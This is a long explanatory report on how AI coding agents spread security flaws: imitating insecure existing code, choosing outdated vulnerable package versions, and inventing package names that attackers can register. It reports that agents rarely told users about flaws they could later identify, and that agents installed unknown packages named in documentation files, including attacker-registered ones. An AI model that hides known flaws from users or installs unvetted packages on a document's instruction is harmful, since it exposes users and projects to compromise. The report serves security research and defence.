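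Developers can act quickly when a warning reaches the right person. Reid, Rahkema and Walden wrote to popular projects that published a security contact address and still had a vulnerable copy. Two-thirds replied, and half of the projects had fixed the flaw a month later. That response was far better than the one to the libpng patches or to Akhoundali and colleagues' pull requests, although projects that publish a security address probably take security more seriously.

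The World of Code data behind these repair figures dates from 2021 or earlier, so the flaws in Reid's two studies are human errors. The obstacles to repair are the same whoever made the mistake, so an AI-written flaw in a copied file should be at least as hard to remove. It may be harder, because these studies include only flaws that someone has already discovered, published and fixed.

### The ETH Zurich experiment

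A coding agent can repeat a mistake without copying the file that contains it. Pearce and colleagues found that inserting a vulnerable function into the prompt made GitHub Copilot's next suggestion less secure. Unlike Copilot in that experiment, an agent chooses which files to read and can open dozens of them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents pick up flaws from the code they read. They gave agents the same tasks and changed only the security of the existing code.

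In the first part, agents wrote the server side of small web applications, such as an invoice generator or a silent auction. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The repository contained up to five finished applications, which the researchers call neighbours. The agent did not need them, and the instructions did not mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, both of which worked correctly. They then tested the agent's application with ordinary use and real attacks, and counted it as a success only if it worked and withstood every attack.

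The second part used 20 tasks from five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each task, the researchers removed code where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake, which lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. The agent had to fill the gap using a short description that did not mention the danger. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. The researchers counted a solution as successful if the project compiled and an input that had triggered the old flaw no longer caused a crash.

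One of these tasks came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to write the missing code that builds the address of a file on the card. Another file in the project contained similar code for a different card, and the agent read that file in both versions of the task. In one version, the file included a check that kept the program inside its reserved memory, and the agent wrote the same check. In the other, the researchers had removed the check, so the agent left it out and the attack worked.

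The two parts use different baselines, so their headline results are not directly comparable. Let *P* be the share of solutions that succeed. In the web tasks, the researchers could remove the neighbours altogether, which allows two separate measurements:

harm from insecure code = *P*(no neighbours) − *P*(insecure neighbours)

benefit from secure code = *P*(secure neighbours) − *P*(no neighbours)

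Adding these gives the full gap between secure and insecure surrounding code. Only the full gap is available for the C and C++ tasks, because the agent cannot fill in missing FFmpeg code without the rest of FFmpeg. The paper's average loss of 3.4 percentage points for the web tasks is therefore the harm alone, while its 35.4 points for C and C++ is the full gap. The full gap for the web tasks is 7.8 points.

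| Agent's model, web tasks | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Some of these effects are small. Each agent attempted every web task three times, which makes 288 solutions under each condition, so a loss of 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 is only six solutions. That could be chance. It is more convincing that all three agents moved in the expected direction, and that the effects grew when the researchers put five neighbours in the repository instead of one. (They ran that comparison with an instruction to follow the existing style, which strengthens imitation.)

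The C and C++ results are much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers tested two more models here, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and all five agents did 25 to 49 points worse with insecure examples. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42 of 100 when it was insecure.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger in these projects because agents have to study the surrounding code to do the task. The gap also depends on how the tasks were chosen. The researchers began with 1,507 known flaws and found 804 whose fix changed a single function. Of these, 253 had similar-looking code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand and kept 20. The 35.4-point gap therefore applies to agents writing security-critical code with a close example to follow, not to everything an agent writes.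 That situation is not rare, since almost a third of the 804 flaws had a possible match.

A further test helps to show that the agents were imitating particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general, for example because insecure neighbours suggested that nobody on the project cared about security. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the application that the agent was writing made little difference, and not in a consistent direction. When the researchers made neighbours insecure in just one way, the agents' code mostly became weaker in that same way. Path traversal, the flaw in the old web server, was among the three types that increased most.

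### What instructions change

Programmers often ask an agent to follow a project's existing style, and this instruction made the problem worse. In the web tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and in the C and C++ tasks the gap widened for all five agents.

| Instruction, C and C++ tasks | Gap between secure and insecure examples |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
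| Follow the repository's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid bringing in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practice | 11 to 32 points |

Of the two warnings in the last row, the general reminder about security narrowed the gap more for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the specific warning about existing code narrowed it more for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Neither warning removed the gap for any agent. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was not.

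In the web tasks, the warning about existing code brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbours. It helped GLM 5.3 somewhat compared with no instruction, and had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also benefited less from secure neighbours when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style. This suggests the warning made agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good examples from bad ones. The general reminder was more useful here because it improved the agents' code even with no neighbours.

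### Recognising a flaw after writing it

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions from three agents in the C and C++ tasks and asked, in the same conversation, whether the code had any bugs. The answers identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of each conversation, they asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of the answers, the explanation was that the agent had followed other code in the project, and that code had a similar flaw.

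| Agent's model | Identified the flaw when asked to look for bugs | Explained the choice by pointing to similarly flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |

The agents may not have known about the flaw while they were writing, because a direct question about bugs prompts checking that the original task did not require. The researchers put the question only to agents whose code was flawed, so these figures do not show how often agents would have reported bugs in sound code. However, vague warnings did not count, and an agent is unlikely to name the precise flaw by luck.

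The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment's results, because a language model's account of why it produced something may not describe what happened. In the experiment, changing only the similar code changed the result.

Agents that were not prompted to look for bugs rarely warned the user about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in the final message for 11.8% of flawed solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A developer who reads only that message would usually not learn of the flaw.

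The models may have seen these public projects in training, which could have affected their success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source code in half of its attempts, but the researchers had cut off network access. GLM 5.3 often wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the original. The models could use any such memory in both versions of a task, so it cannot easily explain the difference in results.

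### From one step to many

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which an agent imitates a flaw, the project accepts the new code, and later agents have two bad examples to follow. They did not test this cycle, since each run in their experiment was a single task whose result was never added to the repository for the next agent.

Their figures do allow a rough calculation. Suppose that an agent's failure rate rises in a straight line with the share of similar code that is insecure, and count every failed solution as insecure. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time with secure examples and 58% of the time with insecure ones. If a share *x* of the existing examples is insecure, the expected share of insecure code among new solutions is

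0.09 + 0.49*x*

At *x* = 0.18, new code is insecure as often as existing code, so the insecure share stops changing. A project that began with no insecure examples would get worse until it reached about that level. One that began with only insecure examples would improve to the same level, because the agent sometimes writes secure code even when all the examples are bad.

With the general security reminder, the same agent failed 0% of the time with secure examples and 32% with insecure ones. The expected share is therefore 0.32*x*, which is always lower than *x*, so new code would gradually dilute the bad examples. On these assumptions, the one-sentence reminder would keep a clean project from slowly declining.

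The straight-line relationship is a guess, and the tasks were hand-picked ones in which the agent had a close example to follow. Real projects also have reviewers who reject some changes and maintainers who fix old code. But the calculation shows that a large effect in one step does not necessarily lead to endless decline. Still, a project that doubles in size can contain more flaws than before even if a smaller share of its code is insecure.

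Agents also imitate good code. In the web tasks, the average gain from secure neighbours was 4.4 points, slightly more than the 3.4-point loss from insecure ones. Fixing a flaw in existing code may therefore improve new code too, because the next agent to read the fix may copy it. In the orphan studies, by contrast, a repair to an original file usually did not reach its copies.

It is also unclear whether agents are worse than people in this respect. The ETH Zurich experiment had no human participants, and programmers imitate existing code too, as the long history of the path traversal flaw suggests. Agents may differ mainly in how much code they write and how little of it anyone reads before another agent uses it as an example.

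## Vulnerable package versions chosen by AI agents

A project can take in a flaw by declaring a package version that contains it, even if nobody copies or imitates faulty code. Coding agents now write many of these declarations. The consequences depend on how the package manager, the program that downloads a project's dependencies, selects what to install.

### From a short list to a tree

Developers list the packages a project needs in a file called a manifest, such as package.json for npm. The package manager downloads each package on the list, reads that package's own manifest, downloads what it finds there, and continues until nothing is missing. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, use a small package called dom-typer as an example. It declares two dependencies and ends up with four:

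```
dom-typer
├── marked
└── @babel/polyfill
    ├── core-js
    └── regenerator-runtime
```

Suppose core-js 2.6.5 has a vulnerability that its maintainers fix in 2.6.6 (the version numbers are only illustrative). Whether dom-typer gets the fix depends on a manifest that its author does not control.

| Entry for core-js in @babel/polyfill's manifest | What a fresh installation of dom-typer gets |
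|---|---|
| 2.6.5 or later, but below 3.0 | The corrected version, 2.6.6 |
| Exactly 2.6.5 | The flawed version, until @babel/polyfill publishes a new release and dom-typer accepts it |

If the maintainers fix the flaw only in version 3.0, neither entry allows the fixed version. By convention, a change in the first number marks a major version, which may break programs written for the previous one, so ranges usually end just before it.

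Even a version range does not help immediately if the project's lock file is older than the correction. The file pins all four packages, including the two that dom-typer does not declare, so core-js stays at 2.6.5 until somebody updates the lock file.

dom-typer may not be vulnerable even if the flawed version is in its tree. If the flaw is in one function of core-js, and nothing dom-typer does leads to a call to that function, an attacker cannot use it. Checking this means following the calls from the program through every package in between, which a scanner that only compares version numbers does not do. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) followed such calls into libraries, written in languages such as C, that some Python packages bundle. Of 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version, only 312 (8%) could reach the flawed code. The share may be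 quite different for flaws in ordinary Python or JavaScript code, but counts of vulnerable trees can greatly overstate the danger.

### How far a flaw reaches and how long it stays

Robinson and colleagues built dependency trees for the current versions of 1,077,946 randomly sampled npm packages. They found at least one known vulnerability in 21.6% of the trees. Half of all the instances came from 23 vulnerabilities. The most common one was in the trees of 24,882 packages, which had 812 dependencies on average. These figures include vulnerabilities that the package at the top of the tree may never reach.

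Half of the vulnerabilities took more than 59 months to fix, counting from the first release that contained them. Maintainers were probably unaware of them for most of that time. In 83% of cases, maintainers released a fix before the public warning, and the median fix came 19 days before the warning.

After a package is corrected, the downstream projects that depend on it still have to adopt the corrected version. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, the main package system for Java. The median vulnerability reached nine downstream projects, and the most widespread reached 4,386. In the 1,677 cases where the researchers could date a downstream project's move to a corrected version, the median delay after that version's release was 86 days. Most projects (85%) moved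 only after the public warning, although a corrected version usually existed before it.

These projects rarely updated in response to the vulnerability. The researchers read 171 of the pull requests and issues connected with the updates, and only 12 mentioned it. Most corrections came through routine maintenance, which was faster when automated. The median delay was 10 days where developers had set up Dependabot to propose new versions, compared with 111 days where there was no sign of Dependabot. Well-maintained projects are probably more likely to set it up, which may explain part of the gap. All these delays exclude projects that never updated. The 1,677 dated cases are less than 4% of the 44,450 in which a project depended on a vulnerable version.

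*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) found that Maven packages took much longer to release a version free of a known flaw when they were many dependency steps away from the flawed package.

| Steps from the flawed package | Position in the dom-typer example | Median days until a clean version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | core-js | 65 |
| 1 | @babel/polyfill | 140 |
| 2 | dom-typer | 334 |
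| 5 | | 676 |
| 10 | | 1,822 |

Przymus and colleagues conclude that small delays add up along the chain, because a typical package put out a clean release only about 40 days after its last vulnerable one. But this measure excludes any earlier releases that still had the flaw. The average delays for each step up to the fifth add up to 569 days, while packages five steps away took 1,145 days on average. So some packages in the middle of the chain were probably slow to act, even if their clean release soon followed their last vulnerable one.

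### Agents' choices compared with people's

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) compared the package versions that agents and people choose in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. They used a public collection of pull requests to popular GitHub projects, 33,596 by agents and 6,618 by people. They extracted every manifest change that added, removed or updated a dependency, then looked up each added or updated version in a vulnerability database. They counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was already public when the author submitted the pull request.

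| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable version chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a corrected version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, repair needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus introductions | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version one and a half times as often as people did, though both did so rarely. The difference in how hard those choices were to fix may matter more. A small upgrade usually fixed the vulnerable versions people chose, and a version range may allow that upgrade to install automatically. More than a third of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a major upgrade, which version ranges usually exclude and which may require changes to the project's own code.

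The table counts changes to manifests, but one change can introduce or fix several vulnerabilities. The paper's breakdown by severity appears to count each vulnerability separately. Its figures add up to 2,418 introduced and 1,439 fixed by agents, and 1,309 introduced and 2,554 fixed by people. On this count, the agents' balance is −979 rather than −98. However, agents introduced critical vulnerabilities at almost the same rate per dependency as people did (290 in total, compared with 305 for people).

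Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the agents and people were doing similar tasks. Judging by their figures, they often were not. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, while those by agents averaged fewer than two. Some of the human ones were probably general clean-ups of a project's dependencies, which tend to remove old flaws. An agent asked to add a button, for example, has no particular reason to do such a clean-up.

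Removing a vulnerable package also counts as a fix, and removals made up about 37% of people's dependency changes but 29.5% of agents'. This explains only a little of the gap in how often they fixed vulnerabilities, because people fixed one in 5.85% of their removals and updates, compared with 2.82% for agents. Without matched tasks, nobody can tell whether the rest of the gap is due to agents having worse judgement or being given different assignments.

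The researchers also read the versions from the manifests without installing the packages, so an entry such as "2.6.5 or later" may have counted as vulnerable even though it would install a corrected version. This could inflate the count for either group, especially the one that writes more version ranges.

### Two ways of counting the same pull requests

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection but came to a more reassuring conclusion. It examined 26,760 agent pull requests in four programming languages and found that only 345 (1.3%) added a dependency. Although 29.5% of the pull requests imported at least one library, this was usually one that the project already had or one built into the language.

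Twist and Zhang count pull requests, while Singla and colleagues count each choice of a package version. Suppose agents submit 100 pull requests, one of which sets up a new project with 40 packages while the rest add none. Twist and Zhang would report that 1% of the pull requests added a dependency. Singla and colleagues would count 40 choices, and if one of the 40 versions was vulnerable, they would report a rate of 2.5%. So their 2.46% does not mean that one agent pull request in 40 adds a vulnerable package. Even if all 924 vulnerable choices had been in separate pull requests, fewer than 3% of the agents' pull requests would have contained one.

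This does not fully reconcile the studies. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies in total, whereas Singla and colleagues' percentages imply that agents added about 24,000. Singla and colleagues included more programming languages and about 7,000 more pull requests, but that seems unlikely to account for an elevenfold difference, and neither paper explains it.

Twist and Zhang may have missed many additions. They found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose programmers use so many small packages. Singla and colleagues may also have counted too many, for example if they treated an entry that moved within a manifest as a removal and an addition. Until someone checks, the share of agents' work that adds dependencies is uncertain.

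Twist and Zhang regard it as good practice that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. Specifying a version makes installations more predictable, but it only helps security if the version is safe, which Twist and Zhang did not check. An agent that leaves the version out will usually get the latest release.

### Why agents choose old versions

The pull requests in both studies date from November 2025 or earlier. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) provide more recent evidence in *YUL*. They built a system that blocks outdated versions, but first measured how often agents choose them. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on each of 60 programming tasks, all of which called for a popular package without naming it. They classed a version as stale if the agent's entry ruled out the latest release.

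Claude declared the package in 146 runs and chose a stale version in 42 of them (29%). But 30 of those 42 runs involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project, where Claude chose a stale version every time. The rate across the other five package systems was 10%, and it was zero in npm and PyPI.

The difference depends mainly on whether the agent looks up the version. For npm and PyPI, Claude usually ran a command that fetches the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agent wrote a version from memory, such as version 4 of a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. In 30 Maven runs each, Claude checked the registry in 24 and chose a stale version in six, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash checked in 14 and chose a stale version in 19.

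A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable, since the newer releases may contain no security fixes. Agents sometimes had a good reason to choose one, such as when the latest release would not work with the tools on the machine. But choosing from memory would explain why so many of the vulnerable choices in Singla and colleagues' study needed a major upgrade. A version that was popular for years appears far more often in a model's training data than one released shortly before training ended.

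Models that cannot look anything up clearly tend to choose old package versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to solve 1,000 Python problems from Stack Overflow and to give a version number for each package they used. Each model's median version was released 9 to 31 months before its training data ended. Different models also tended to name the same versions. For requests, a package for fetching web pages, 75% of the answers gave version 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability. These shared choices are another way the same flaw can arise independently in unrelated projects.

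The study found that 37% to 56% of the solutions, depending on the model, included a package version with a known vulnerability. This overstates how often models choose vulnerable versions. The researchers used only packages with at least one vulnerability on record. When a model did not give a version, they also filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any known flaw in it. Django 6.0.1 is the most common entry on their list of vulnerable versions, with 400 instances across all ten models. Nearly all of these models finished training before that version existed, and the paper reports elsewhere that GPT-5.4 never named a version newer than its training data, so most of the 400 must come from the researchers' substitution. The evidence that models favour the same old versions is stronger than the evidence for the overall rate.

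Agents also install vulnerable versions that people have chosen. In one test in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents had to set up Python projects whose manifests required an exact version with a published vulnerability. The test covered ten widely used packages and nine combinations of agent and settings, and the agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. They were following the file, as a person in a hurry probably would, but an agent that does this without a warning misses a chance to stop a human error from spreading.

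### AI-written flaws in shared libraries

The flaws described so far were in packages that mostly predate AI tools, and the agents' error was to choose vulnerable versions. An AI-written flaw inside a popular library could do more damage, because every project that installs the library would inherit it. No published case appears to trace such a flaw from an AI model's output to the programs that inherited it, but two incidents from 2025 come close.

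One incident involved Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. On 21 August 2025, someone contributed an automated job that checked the titles of pull requests to Nx. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack* notes that the contribution was labelled "Generated with Claude Code". According to the advisory on OSV, a public vulnerability database, the job inserted each title directly into a command, so anyone could run code on the project's system by putting it in a title. The maintainers soon removed the job from the main branch, but it remained in an outdated branch. The attacker appears to have used that branch, according to The Hacker News (2025).

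The attacker then published eight malicious releases on npm, which were available for about 5 hours and 20 minutes, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025). AI-written code very probably gave the attacker a way in. But the flaw was in the project's own automation, and users downloaded malware that the attacker had added, not a copy of the AI's mistake.

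The other incident is closer to an inherited flaw, but its cause is less clear. In March 2025, the internet company Cloudflare released a library for building login servers. *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider* describes it as largely written with Claude's help. Before such a server sends a logged-in user back to the app they came from, it must check that the app has registered the return address. The library did not make this check, so an attacker could exploit servers built with it.

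In OpenCVE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the library's human author takes responsibility, admitting to having thought about this check a lot while designing the library and then failing to make sure it was in the code. That does not settle whether Claude left it out or the author wrote that part. The notice also doesn't include the number of affected servers. The same information is missing for the flaw in the x402 toolkit on the Vibe Security Radar's list. Someone could use npm's records to count the public packages that depend on either library, but many of the programs built with them will be private and won't appear in any registry.

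## Invented package names in documentation and agent instructions

AI models sometimes name packages that are in no registry. If a programmer tries to install one, the package manager normally reports an error, and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name and publish a harmful package under it, and the next attempt to install it will succeed. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for low-quality AI output. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025) traces the term to an April 2025 conversation with Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation.

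### Why the false names sound right

A language model writes a name piece by piece, favouring pieces that often follow similar text in its training data. Unless the model can run a search, nothing checks the finished name against a registry. Package names follow patterns, often joining a framework to a function, so familiar parts can easily combine into a name that looks real. This is probably how react-codemod and jscodeshift became react-codeshift. The instruction to run react-codeshift also included rename-unsafe-lifecycles, the name of a real script listed on npm's *react-codemod* page. Someone who knew these tools would have recognised most of the line, which probably made the mistake harder to notice.

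In *Slopsquatting*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that models invented the most package names when a task combined several new or specialised technologies, which had few examples in the models' training data. They also used package names from other programming languages.

Different models can invent the same package name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two reasons. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and several companies train their models on those tutorials. Models also extend a naming convention too far. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that used @opentelemetry/auto, which does not exist, next to @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node, which does. This mistake was harmless because only the publisher that owns the @opentelemetry prefix can register names under it, but most invented Python names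 have no such protection.

These explanations fit the examples, but nobody has traced the cause inside a model.

### How often models invent names

The best-known measurement of invented package names is by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in response to Python and JavaScript questions. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

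Only 7% of the output included a command to install a package, so the researchers showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They then asked which packages would be needed to answer the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, which were all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download.

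Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Churilov asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Models tested | Share of package names that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2024 or earlier (Spracklen and colleagues) | 5.2% |
| Open models, 2024 or earlier (Spracklen and colleagues) | 21.7% |
| Five leading companies' models, April 2026 (Churilov) | 3.6% to 5.0% |

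DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in Churilov's test, had an invented-name rate of 4.8%, so it was no longer much worse than the commercial models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024, but the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model. An import line names a module, which can have a different name from its package. Churilov removed the mismatches that appear on a published list, along with other false alarms, which lowered the rates from an earlier version of the paper by about a fifth, but rarer mismatches remain. The test also reused the original questions, which have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer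 models' training data. The real change since 2024 could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the table suggests.

Small models still invent names often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share across all its answers was 48%. The average rises to 32.3% if the count of invented packages includes modules that come with Python but that a model listed as separate packages.

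In the programming language Go, a package's name is usually a web address, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses produced by a small, compressed model did not exist.

### Names that keep coming back

An attacker gains almost nothing by registering a package name that a model invents only once. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 questions that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%.

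This pattern suggests that many invented names are not random slips. Raising a model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, produced more invented names. But restricting the models to their most likely choices also slightly increased the number on average. That would make sense if the false name is often the most likely choice.

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the different invented names were each produced by only one model. The few names that several models share still matter, because models repeat them often. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, 104 of which all five models had produced. Those 104 make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the times that a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). More than half of them differ from a real package's name by a single character.

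In July 2026, Kovacs reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had exploited invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. Criminals do not seem to have done much of this yet. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which made it possible to check whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In that time, one of the 104 listed names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unlisted names (1.1%) were registered. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

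Of those 25 registrations, one is known to have contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

### Agents that can check

Churilov did not test agents that can search the web or a package registry, and such agents should make fewer of these mistakes. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of package versions, Claude Opus 5.5 usually looked up the latest release on npm or PyPI, and that lookup would fail if the package did not exist.

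Few studies have measured agents directly, and those are small. In 2025, Park gave 100 programming tasks to eleven models without search tools, then manually ran the ten tasks that produced the most invented names through Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live search and documentation services, still invented some names, but fewer than the other two agents.

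The true benefit may have been smaller. Park chose those ten tasks because the plain models had done badly on them. Some of those results were probably bad luck, so a second attempt would have looked better even without an agent's tools. Some tasks may also have asked for software that did not exist. An AI system wrote them, and one of the invented names that Park discusses appears in the diagram of the tasks' subjects.

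*An AI Skill for Skeptical Dependency Management* reported in January 2026 that Claude still confidently suggested Ruby packages that did not exist. It offered a remedy, an instruction file telling the agent to check the registry first. Instruction files can also cause the problem, because an agent that would look up a package name it had thought of itself may run one named in a file without checking.

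### How react-codeshift spread

The react-codeshift instruction was in such a file. All 47 skills in the original upload arrived in a single commit, apparently without human review. Two months later, in December 2025, Eriksen searched GitHub and found the false name in more than 200 repositories. By mid-January, when Eriksen registered the name, 237 repositories contained it, most of them direct forks.

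Eriksen found no popular projects among the copies, but the original is popular. The directory Claude Marketplaces lists 12,700 installs for wshobson's *React Modernization*, one of the two skills that contained the false name, and 41,800 GitHub stars for its repository. These figures date from August 2026 or later, after the skill had been corrected, so they do not show how many people installed the faulty version. The install command copies the skill into the user's project, where a later correction to the original may not reach it.

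The correction came within two months of Eriksen's registration. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit dated 7 March, describes commands that use the real jscodeshift. (It still gives the skill a warning, because the new commands download scripts from the internet and run them.)

At least one copy stayed wrong for months after the original was corrected. HermeticOrmus's *React Modernization*, a copy in another project, still contained the instruction to run react-codeshift when a skills directory listed it as last updated eight months earlier. The directory page is undated, but the faulty file did not exist before 17 October 2025, so the listing must be from about June 2026 or later, when the original had been correct for at least three months. The directory also offered a command for installing the copy, which gave the error another way to spread.

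### What the downloads show

Eriksen attributes very few downloads to agents. After about 74 downloads on the first day, npm recorded 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days, 12 in all.

These 12 downloads show that something kept requesting the package after the usual burst of scanning had ended. One computer could have made several of the requests, so the number of people or machines involved is unknown. The requests could have come from a person typing the command from the file or from a slow scanner. The downloads also do not show that anyone ran the package.

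Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells protection against this kind of attack and benefits if the danger looks serious. That is a reason for caution about the downloads, which are open to interpretation. It matters much less for the commit and its copies, which anyone can look up on GitHub. Eriksen also says that nobody was harmed.

An earlier case had far more downloads, but their cause is less certain. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and looked for invented package names that recurred. In January 2024 he published a harmless package under one of those names, huggingface-cli, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Spracklen and colleagues report that other projects came to depend on it.

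However, people could easily have made this mistake without AI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had a real tool that users ran by typing huggingface-cli, but the package containing it had a different name. Anyone who knew the command might have guessed that the package had the same name. In The Register's *AI code suggestions sabotage software supply chain* (2025), Larson lists this confusion among the ordinary reasons people request packages that do not exist, along with typing errors and the names of companies' internal packages. Larson thinks counting the attempts caused by AI is probably impossible unless AI companies share more data. Registries could log every failed request to learn which missing names are in demand, but they would not learn where people got those names.

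A 2026 experiment did identify the software making the requests. It concerned llms.txt files, which websites provide to help AI systems navigate them. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 of these files on 6,214 websites of technology companies, defence contractors and other large firms. On 120 of the sites (1.9%), a file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run.

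Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had run one of the packages, and a few dozen more responses followed. According to an account reposted on nostr.ae, the packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and those programs were coding agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* names the three agents in its title. These records are much stronger evidence than download counts that agents install unknown packages because of instructions in a document.

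TechRadar also lists human error, copying mistakes and renamed or abandoned packages as possible causes, and gives no breakdown, so the names alone are not evidence that AI invented them. A language model may not have written the files either. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that a plugin had produced two thirds of the 584,107 files it examined, and a plugin can build such a file from a site's existing pages without using AI.

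### Other errors in AI-written documentation

A package name can be wrong even if the package exists. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model recommending tabula for extracting tables from PDF files, when the right package is tabula-py. PyPI has a package called tabula, but it formats tables as plain text, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last updated in 2012. Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of AI-invented packages, and all four were on PyPI.

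Churilov's method would count tabula as a correct answer because it treats any name that was already registered as real. The rates of 3.6% to 5.0% therefore leave out wrong recommendations that name a registered package, and nobody seems to know how common these are. Now that Eriksen has registered react-codeshift, it would also pass a check for whether the name exists, but the package is empty and the instructions still cannot work.

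Documentation can also describe functions, settings or commands that a real package does not have. A call to a function that does not exist usually stops the program with an error, and a stranger cannot make the call work by registering the function's name. A false description of a real function is harder to notice. If a guide says that a time limit is in seconds when it is in milliseconds, a programmer who enters 30 gets a limit of 0.03 seconds. The program may work on a fast test machine and fail on a slow network, and by then the setting may have been copied into other projects.

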